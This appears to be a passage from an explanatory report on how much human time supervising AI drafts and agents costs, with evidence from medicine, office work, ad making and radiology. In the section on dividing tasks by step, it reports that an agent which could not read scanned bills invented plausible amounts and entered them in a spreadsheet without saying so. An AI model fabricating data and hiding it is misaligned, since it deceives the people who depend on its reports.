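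Some of the time spent on an agent's work may also come much later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants built websites with agents or mostly by themselves, then answered questions about their code and extended it. The agents made them more productive, but they understood their code less well. Someone who has to repair that code months later will first need to work out how it functions, and by then the original change will already have been counted as a gain.

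## Measured effects in medicine and office work

Hospitals can measure how AI changes the time work takes more precisely than most offices can, because electronic health records log when a physician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. Most medical studies are about assistants that draft text for a physician to check, not agents that act. They still show the basic trade-off in supervising AI, because a physician who gets a draft types less but has to read it.

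### Drafted replies to patients

In the summer of 2023, UC San Diego Health offered some of its physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' questions about refills, test results, paperwork and general matters. Physicians could start from the draft or from a blank page. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteers to receive the drafts either immediately or three weeks later. They used logged times for 10,679 replies to compare these volunteers with 70 other physicians who had no drafts.

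With AI-drafted replies, physicians took 21.8% longer to read messages before they started replying (interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Their writing time fell by 5.9%, though that could be due to chance. A typical message had taken about 26 seconds to read and 70 to answer, so physicians read for about six seconds longer and wrote for perhaps four seconds less. The replies patients received were also 17.9% longer.

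In one example, a patient wrote about elbow pain, and the draft suggested considering an x-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the first sentence, explained that an x-ray was unlikely to show much, and asked the patient to come in for an examination. The physician had to think through the case anyway to see that the draft's advice was premature.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* separates drafts that clinicians used from drafts they mostly threw away. The table shows median times, so the rows don't add up exactly.

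| How the clinician replied | Before starting to write | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From a draft, keeping more than 10% | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| From a draft, keeping less than 10% | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

A usable draft saved four seconds in total, which is well within chance, and a discarded one wasted 14 seconds. If these figures are accurate, about 78% of the drafts clinicians start from would have to be usable to break even. But clinicians chose when to start from a draft, so the messages in the three rows may have differed.

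Other pilots had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies. In real use, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians still felt less burdened. In a pilot described in *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*, clinicians used only about 20% of the drafts and reply times didn't change, but their average task load score fell from 61.31 to 47.26. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes as long.

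Newer models write drafts that need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from Epic, the record system's vendor, averaged 2.38. Drafts from systems that the institution had built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The researchers didn't time the editing, and both models are now outdated. Physicians still have to read even a good draft.

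### Notes written by a listening AI

An ambient scribe records a physician's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the medical record, which the physician then reviews and edits. It could save more time than a drafted reply, because notes take longer to write. Checking should also be easier, since the physician can compare the draft with her memory of the visit.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial that began in November 2024. The trial randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group (interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX made no significant difference.

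UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians given Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla accounts for about 23 of the 41 seconds saved. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole effect came from those visits, it saved about 78 seconds in each, though physicians probably chose the visits where they expected it to help.

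They also reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns. To catch an omission, the physician has to remember what the note left out.

A second randomized trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), found a larger saving. In it, 66 practitioners in Wisconsin received the scribe Abridge in three waves. They used it for a median of 71% of their notes and spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. The apparent reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations. In a sample of 6,110 notes, those written with the scribe matched the final billing diagnoses better than those written without it, scoring 6.87 against 5.94 out of 10.

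The largest study, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, wasn't randomized. It compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't, at five US institutions over more than two years. Those with scribes spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation (10%) but only 13 minutes less in the record system as a whole (3%), and their after-hours work didn't change significantly. The 32% of users who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time. In The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, the researchers suggest that some of the saved time went to other work, such as checking documentation for accuracy and answering patients' messages.

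Few studies measure editing time separately. In simulated consultations, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%. But clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the AI's note, and the whole encounter wasn't significantly shorter. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, revising the draft took an average of 15.2% of the consultation's length, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit. That study had no usable comparison group because most of its control recordings were incomplete.

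Logs can also misstate how long documentation takes. In a Singapore study, trained observers instead timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians between December 2024 and May 2025 (Tan, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). Documentation took 4.5 minutes with a scribe and 5.3 without, but the total time per patient didn't change significantly. Clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the time with a scribe, up from 69.6%. So patients seem to have received much of the benefit as attention, which a calculation of minutes saved would not count.

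Pooled estimates of the effect differ in size. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that counted review and editing, and found that AI reduced documentation time by 0.72 standard deviations. The results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that small studies with disappointing results may be missing. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* estimated a reduction of 0.24 for ambient scribes, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61.

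AI scribes seem to relieve physicians more than the time saved would explain. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, task load on a 400-point scale fell by 39.9 points with DAX, which did not save significant time, and by 31.7 points with Nabla, although the interval for Nabla just included zero. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but it compared the same people before and after, with no control group. The senior researcher of the five-site study considers the time savings too small to fully explain the lower burnout. Physicians who no longer type while listening also switch attention less, which may matter more to them than finishing a few minutes earlier.

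Whether an AI scribe saves time also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) reviews two emergency department studies with opposite results. In one, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe, because they had to write more of the note themselves when using the AI. In the other, an AI scribe cut the time from 3 minutes 50 seconds with standard documentation to 2 minutes 45 seconds, though physicians in that department used it for only 11.2% of patients.

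### Making ads with an agent

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which people recruited online in October 2024 had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. A program randomly paired each person with another participant or with an agent running on GPT-4o, without telling them which. The partners shared a chat window and a workspace. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to decide whether to act, and it could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. Only people could submit an ad. Participants could win a $100 prize based on the number and quality of their ads. The analysis covers 2,234 participants.

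People with an agent made 50% more ads per worker than people in human pairs. The totals imply about 5.8 ads per person with an agent and 3.9 per person in the pairs, or 7.8 per pair, so one person with an agent produced about three quarters as much as two people together. Ju and Aral therefore call the agent a partial substitute for a second person.

The experiment had nobody working alone, so it can't show whether the agent saved its user more time than it took up. If a person working alone would also have made 5.8 ads, the agent added nothing, and the result shows only how much time two people lose by coordinating with each other. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap and cite earlier studies in which AI tools made individuals more productive.

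Independent raters scored the text of ads from teams with an agent about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images about 0.1 points lower. The ads from these teams also resembled each other more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well. Better text led to more clicks, but a gain of 0.3 points raises the click rate by only about 1%.

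People who worked with an agent put less effort into writing and more into coordination. They sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and edited the text directly 73% less. A larger share of their messages concerned the task, with more instructions and planning and less small talk. The agent did 58% of the text work, compared with 50% for a human partner. People who kept their messages to the task made better-rated ads with an agent, whereas in human pairs friendly conversation was associated with producing more ads. But Ju and Aral didn't assign anyone a style of communication, so people who were good at the task may have chatted less with an agent. The experiment also didn't measure how long people spent on their messages.

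Few experiments have measured the time people spend with agents in other office work. Ju and Aral note that earlier randomized studies mostly gave people chatbots, which couldn't act in a shared workspace. In one study they cite, a chatbot cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. In another, AI assistance raised productivity in customer support by 15%. Neither figure applies to an agent that changes a customer's account or files a legal document, because the person supervising it also has to prevent or undo unwanted actions. Such supervision is common. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports that 63% of the 1,100 developers and technology professionals in a 2026 Stack Overflow survey said they rarely or never let agents finish tasks without human intervention.

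### "Botsitting" and "workslop"

The most quoted figures on office work come from surveys. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) introduced the word "botsitting" for "the unrecognized work required to make AI usable". In December 2025 and January 2026, Glean surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who mostly use computers, 3,000 in the US and 1,500 each in the UK and Australia. They reported saving about 11 hours a week through AI and spending 6.4 on botsitting. While 75% said AI made them more productive, only 13% said it had significantly improved their organisation's performance.

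Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports that workers spent 2.3 of the 6.4 hours giving the AI context, 2.2 supervising its output and 1.7 debugging mistakes. These tasks correspond closely to specifying, verifying and correcting, but the survey covered all workplace AI, from chatbots to agents.

It is unclear whether workers had already deducted botsitting from the 11 hours. If they hadn't, they saved 4.6 hours. They also spent 27% of their AI time, about 4.7 hours a week, learning tools and building agents, and deducting that from the 4.6 hours would leave nothing. People's own estimates of time saved can also be badly wrong, as METR's first trial of developers showed. Glean sells software that gives AI access to a company's information, which is the remedy its report recommends.

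Glean reports that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", or passing on AI-generated work that they haven't adequately checked or don't understand. That figure needs care because Glean's definition also includes using unapproved tools, which 38% of workers said they did but which is little evidence of whether they checked the output. The survey's more specific answers are more informative. 41% of workers surveyed said they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain, and 12% said they knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong.

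"Workslop" means AI-generated reports and memos that look acceptable but leave colleagues with more work. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, an article on the news site Futurism, attributes the finding to a Stanford survey and says it applies to most workers who have to use AI on the job. The article gives neither the sample nor the questions, and its conclusion that AI is more trouble than it's worth goes far beyond what a survey of impressions can establish. Respondents to such a survey also often have to guess whether AI wrote a bad memo, and they may not notice its part in a good one.

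There is similar reason to doubt self-reported time savings in medicine. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, those who used generative AI for documentation estimated that it saved them about 26 minutes a day. But they reported about the same documentation burden as comparable colleagues who didn't use it. The researchers suggest that checking and editing use up part of the time saved.

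### Why a firm may not see the savings

Suppose the analyst skips her 15-minute check and sends the agent's report to six store managers. Each doubts the figures and spends five minutes checking their own store's. She saves 15 minutes, but the managers spend 30, so the company loses 15 overall. In a survey, she would report the saving, while the managers would probably think of their five minutes as ordinary reading. Code reviewers face the same problem when agents help their colleagues write more code.

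Saving time on writing medical notes can also create more work for the people who read them. Wolfe and Welsh list a study in which clinicians with DAX Copilot spent 20.4% less time on their notes, but the notes became 20.6% longer. Other physicians may have to read those notes for years. The time saved could still be worth it if the longer notes contain more useful information.

Sometimes an employer deliberately shifts the checking to someone else. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a health system in Massachusetts where AI drafts the notes and a remote human scribe reviews them, finalises them and enters them into the record. If the scribe earns a quarter of a physician's pay and takes twice as long, the check costs half as much as a physician's would. This only works if the scribe knows enough about the visit to notice what is missing from the note.

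Time savings can also produce little revenue, even when no one takes on extra work. Clinicians in the five-site study saved 16 minutes of documentation a day, or 80 minutes over five clinic days, but saw only half a patient more per week, which brought in $167 a month per clinician. A minute or two saved after each visit rarely adds up to a free appointment. Clinicians can spend that time on patients or messages instead, which may be a good use of it but doesn't increase revenue.

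A saving is easier to find in the accounts when it eliminates an expense. In the Wisconsin health system, the number of practitioners using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35, and Afshar and Baumann report that scribe costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each practitioner who stopped using one. Their trial had found a saving of 20 minutes a day, but the $4.4 million came from replacing a paid service.

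Managers may also overestimate the savings because somebody else does the checking. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 8,989 regular AI users by the consulting firm BCG, 60% of leaders said they saved at least a workday per week, compared with 42% of employees without managerial duties. Leaders may be handing AI's output to their staff to check, or they may have more work that suits AI, and the survey doesn't show which.

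### Gains and losses in terms of the break-even formula

These results differ mostly because the tasks differ in how long they take by hand, how hard they are to check, and how much damage a missed error does.

| | Replies to patients | Notes on visits | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Drafts text | Drafts text | Acts in a shared workspace |
| Checking | Extra reading cancels the saved writing | Physician remembers the visit | A glance at a short text and a picture |
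| Reliability | Clinicians edit nearly every draft they use | Occasional significant mistakes | Better text but worse images than human pairs |
| Missed error | Wrong advice to a patient | Misleading medical record | A weak ad |
| Measured effect | No clear saving | From no clear saving to about 20 minutes a day | 50% more per worker than in human pairs |

A physician who can write a reply by hand in 70 seconds will save less than that with an agent's draft, because she still has to read it. She could save more time on a longer reply that requires looking up several test results. An agent that looked up the results could help more than one that only supplied the wording, but she would then have to check that it had found everything relevant.

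Ads are the easiest to supervise, because a person can judge one in seconds and a bad one does little harm. The same agent would be much less useful for writing dosage instructions, even if it were just as reliable, because someone would have to check each one carefully. The Utah pilot likewise began with physicians approving every AI-issued prescription.

Notes fall in between, and their result is the hardest to interpret. A physician who glances at a draft before signing it spends less time than one who compares it with her memory of the visit, so in a trial that measures only time, her carelessness looks like a gain. Both trials of scribes also assessed quality. In one, physicians reported how often they noticed mistakes. In the other, researchers graded thousands of notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. Neither result shows how many of the scribes' mistakes the physicians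 overlooked, and the formula can't convert minutes saved into a net benefit without that number.

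## Dividing work between people and agents

A physician who checks every AI-drafted note spends time on notes that were already right. If she knew in advance which notes the AI would get wrong, she could write those herself and use the rest without checking them. Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. It requires that they make mistakes on different cases, and that someone or something can tell which of them should handle each case.

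### An example with refund claims

Suppose the furniture chain gets 1,000 refund claims a month. About 700 are routine, and the other 300 are unusual, such as one for a custom-made sofa that arrived in the wrong fabric. The AI is very good at routine claims and poor at unusual ones, while the clerk is equally good at both. The table shows how often each gets the decision right.

| Who decides | Routine claims | Unusual claims | All claims |
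|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
| Clerk | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Each claim goes to the better side | 95% | 85% | 92% |
| A fifth of each kind goes to the wrong side | 93% | 80% | 89.1% |

Alone, the clerk and the agent are almost equally accurate. With perfect routing, the company decides 920 claims correctly, and the clerk handles only 300. At ten minutes per claim, that takes her 50 hours a month, compared with 167 if she handled every claim. If a fifth of each kind of claim is misrouted, she handles 380 and the company still decides 891 correctly. In this example, routing is more accurate than the clerk alone as long as it misroutes less than about 48% of each kind.

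The gain depends on the AI's weakness being predictable. If the AI were right 84.5% of the time on every kind of claim, its average would be the same, but no division of the claims between it and the clerk could raise overall accuracy above 85%. An AI that was right 90% of the time on every kind would need none of the clerk's time, but it would still be less accurate alone than the uneven AI is with her help.

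The clerk could also review every claim alongside the AI's answer. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on about 977 of the 1,000 claims, so a clerk who always knew which answer to trust would do much better than any routing by type. But she would have to work on all 1,000 claims again, and in experiments people have often been bad at knowing when to trust the AI.

### Experiments on people working with AI

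*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

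People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the two sides alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementarity. The result depended on the task and on which side was stronger:

| Experiments | Together, compared with the better side alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
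| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content was estimated from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate how the result depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the combinations they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

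It's hard to tell from these averages whether working with AI saves effort. If a person and an AI together are slightly less accurate than the AI alone, the person's time makes the combination an even worse choice. But a combination that is slightly less accurate than the person alone might take her half as long. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that including a person can be worthwhile if she prevents rare but very harmful errors, which an average score may hide.

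Emami and colleagues argue that complementarity may look rare partly because of what researchers study. Incentives favour work on autonomous AI, and experiments with people are expensive. The original experiments also mostly predate generative AI, which is better suited to creating content.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), addresses the second point. It used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI, extract the numbers and combine them. As of October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this gap to −0.20.

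In the 2024 analysis, people who were better than the AI still gained from its help, but this finding may not carry over. In the newer analysis, the large gains over people working alone occurred when the AI was better than the people. The newer analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of the models in them are probably well behind current ones.

The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the newer analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. This is only a correlation, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, but it is a reason to look at how people can divide the work.

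### Learning when to defer

A simple way to divide cases is to let the AI decide when it is confident and send the rest to a person. But confidence alone is a crude guide, because some cases are hard for the person too, and sending those on takes up the person's time without improving the result.

Learning to defer is a more careful version. A program called a router learns from past cases which ones to leave to the AI and which to give to an expert. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), asking the expert pays if

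expected loss with the AI − expected loss with the expert > fee for asking the expert

In the refund example, the clerk spends ten minutes on each claim. On an unusual claim, she lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 40% to 15%. If a wrong decision wastes an hour, she saves an average of 15 minutes, so the router should send her the claim. If it wastes only half an hour, she saves 7.5 minutes, which is less than she spends, so the router should leave the claim to the AI even though she is better at it. When a wrong decision wastes less than 40 minutes, the most efficient division gives her no claims.

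The router therefore needs estimates of how well both the expert and the AI handle each kind of case. These are hard to get when one side is much stronger or one kind of case is rare. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) tested routers that chose between language models and found that an existing method tended toward extremes. A router like that might send the clerk nearly every claim or hardly any.

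Amin and colleagues point out that learning to defer also treats the person's decisions as fixed. The router passes her the case without any of the AI's information, so the AI can't mislead her, but she can't learn from it either.

### Dividing a task by step

Many jobs that don't consist of separate cases still have some steps that suit people better and others that suit agents better. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 hired professionals with four agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents, all now outdated, were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

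On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. An average task cost $24.79 with a person and $0.94 or $2.39 with the two OpenHands agents, not counting the time someone would need to check the result. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. They solved nearly everything by writing programs, even design tasks, and did badly on steps that required looking at something. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

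About a quarter of the professionals' workflows involved AI tools. Professionals who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those without it, while those who had it do the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the result. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on about nine workflows where AI did particular steps and three where it did the whole task, and the professionals chose how to use AI themselves. Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled people were more likely to hand over the whole task.

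The researchers then deliberately divided the steps between a person and an agent. The Manus agent had failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the file directory. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet, and the analysis took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. In this demonstration, the researchers already knew which step the agent would fail. Someone with a new task would first have to find that out.

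Wang and colleagues recommend giving agents the steps that a program can carry out reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and leaving people the steps that depend on seeing, such as reading a scanned bill. Steps like designing a logo fall in between. This division can also change without a new model. When the researchers gave an agent a description of how people had handled the scanned bills, it read them one by one and got the spreadsheet right.

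Dividing a task adds handovers, which take time. Suppose the analyst's one-hour sales report takes 10 minutes of choosing files and rules, 35 minutes of calculations and charts, and 15 minutes of commentary. If an agent does the calculations reliably, and she spends 5 minutes handing them over and 10 checking them, the report takes her 40 minutes. Handing over the whole report takes her 20 minutes when the agent gets it right and 80 when she has to start again by hand. Dividing the task is faster on average if the agent gets fewer than two thirds of whole reports right. But if she split the calculations into six pieces and handed over every other one, the three handovers would take up nearly all the time she saved, before she had checked anything.

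### Asking for decisions instead of attention

A person can also leave the whole process to the agent and step in only when it needs a decision. Knowledge at Wharton recommends designing jobs around judgement instead of constant monitoring, so that people decide whether to trust the AI and don't have to check everything.

Suppose an agent processes 200 supplier invoices a day. An analyst who watched it for half a minute per invoice would spend 100 minutes, and almost none of the invoices would need her attention. If the agent instead referred ten invoices to her, each with the order and delivery note attached, she would spend 40 minutes at four minutes per invoice. She would also be more likely to stay alert, because every invoice she saw would require a decision. Waymo's remote staff already work this way.

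The request has to contain the facts she needs to make a decision. "Approve invoice 4471?" makes it easy to click yes, whereas "The supplier billed 40 chairs, but the warehouse received 36" gives her something to judge. Even then, she sees only what the agent refers to her, so an invoice that it confidently misreads never reaches her.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Two large medical studies show that the way people and AI share the work can matter a lot. In the first, people had to combine the AI's advice on each case with their own judgement.

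In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

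Seeing the AI's predictions made the radiologists about 4% slower and moved their estimates closer to the AI's, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make the radiologists more accurate, so they had useful information of their own but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

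Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes, which together explain the pattern. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view, and they double-counted X-ray evidence that both they and the AI had used, as people do in Amin and colleagues' model. Underweighting the prediction only reduces its benefit, so the double counting explains the harm.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, using one lung condition as the main example and assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, the most accurate division would lead to fewer harmful mistakes and save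 about $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

Nobody has tried this division in a clinic, and radiologists might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI was unsure about. The AI also dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusion may not hold for generative AI, which does more than predict. Their calculation is still good evidence against assuming that results will improve if people are simply shown an AI's prediction.

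### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In breast cancer screening, more than 99% of mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Radiologists therefore spend almost all their reading time on normal images. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram.

A Swedish trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström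 and colleagues, 2026) report the results.

| | AI-supported screening | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
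| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (76 more), with no significant increase in false alarms. Only 11 fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings in the following two years. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm.

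The whole improvement can't be credited to sorting. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI also marked suspicious areas in the images for the radiologists. Sorting reduced the number of readings by removing most of the second ones, but the marks may have contributed more to finding the additional cancers, since they can draw attention to a spot that a radiologist would have missed. The two medical studies are therefore not a clean comparison of sorting with advice, because the Swedish radiologists also got advice from the AI. The studies also used different images and AI systems.

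Other studies support the finding that AI sorting saves work. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies, most of them simulations on past data, covering about a million examinations. Screening in which AI sorted the examinations needed 44% to 70% fewer initial readings, found about as many cancers and called back 11% fewer women. When AI replaced the second radiologist on every examination, detection also stayed about the same, but some of the work may have moved to settling disagreements between the AI and the first radiologist. Sorting can also work for chest X-rays. In the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, AI cleared an average of 42.3% of images without a radiologist and caught 97.8% of the abnormal ones.

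A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further than the Swedish trial by letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms alone. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists never saw about two thirds of the examinations. According to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detected cancers rose by 15.2%. But the share of women called back also rose by 14.8%, exceeding the study's limit.

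Those additional callbacks matter because each takes much longer than a reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) assumes that a radiologist needs one minute to read a Norwegian screening mammogram and an hour to examine a woman who is called back. With these times, the Swedish trial's 48,444 fewer readings saved about 807 hours, and its 83 additional callbacks used 83 of those hours. The true saving is probably somewhat smaller, because the examinations that still get two readings are the riskiest and may take longer than average.

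Hovda and colleagues estimate that radiologists at Norway's breast centres spend only 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so halving the readings would free just 4.5%. If the callback rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than the AI had saved. In that case, the reason to use AI would be the extra cancers it helps find.

### When the division stops working

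Routing by confidence works only if the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. If the AI in the refund example is wrongly confident about half of the unusual claims and decides them itself, the number of right decisions falls from 920 to about 883. If it is confident about all of them, the number falls to 845, and the company would have done slightly better with the clerk alone. The agent that invented amounts for the scanned bills gave no sign of doubt that a router could have used. It is therefore safer to route by features that don't depend on the AI's confidence, such as whether a claim involves custom-made furniture.

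The harm from a wrong score also depends on whether a person still reads the mammogram. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, so a cancer with a low score missed only a second reading, whereas in the Spanish study nobody would have read it.

A new model can make a good division of work obsolete. If the AI improves to 97% on routine claims and 90% on unusual ones, it gets 949 claims right on its own. A company that still sends the unusual ones to the clerk gets 934 right and uses 50 hours of her time.

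An improved model can also make the combined result worse. Suppose a new version gets 75% of unusual claims right and 98% of routine ones, except for the 100 routine claims that involve a discount code, of which it gets only 70% right. Alone, it gets 883 claims right, up from 845. But if it still handles all the routine claims and the clerk handles the unusual ones, the total drops from 920 to 913. If the clerk also took over the discount claims, the total would rise to 928. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 study, which also found that updates making an AI more accurate could hurt the team because people relied on it too much. Someone therefore has to measure the accuracy of both the clerk and the model again after each update, which adds to the time spent on coordination.

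Dividing work this way can also change the person's skills and workload. A clerk who sees only unusual claims loses practice with routine ones, as Bainbridge's plant operators lost practice when they only watched. She may also lose her sense of what a normal claim looks like, which she needs to spot unusual ones. Her days become harder because the claims that used to give her a rest now go to the AI.

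The company could send her a random tenth of the routine claims. That would keep her in practice, but it would take her about 12 hours a month and lead to about seven more wrong decisions, since the AI is better at these claims. If the AI also decided those 70 claims without her seeing its answers, the company could compare her decisions with the AI's and notice when the division of work needed changing, provided it eventually found out which decisions were right.
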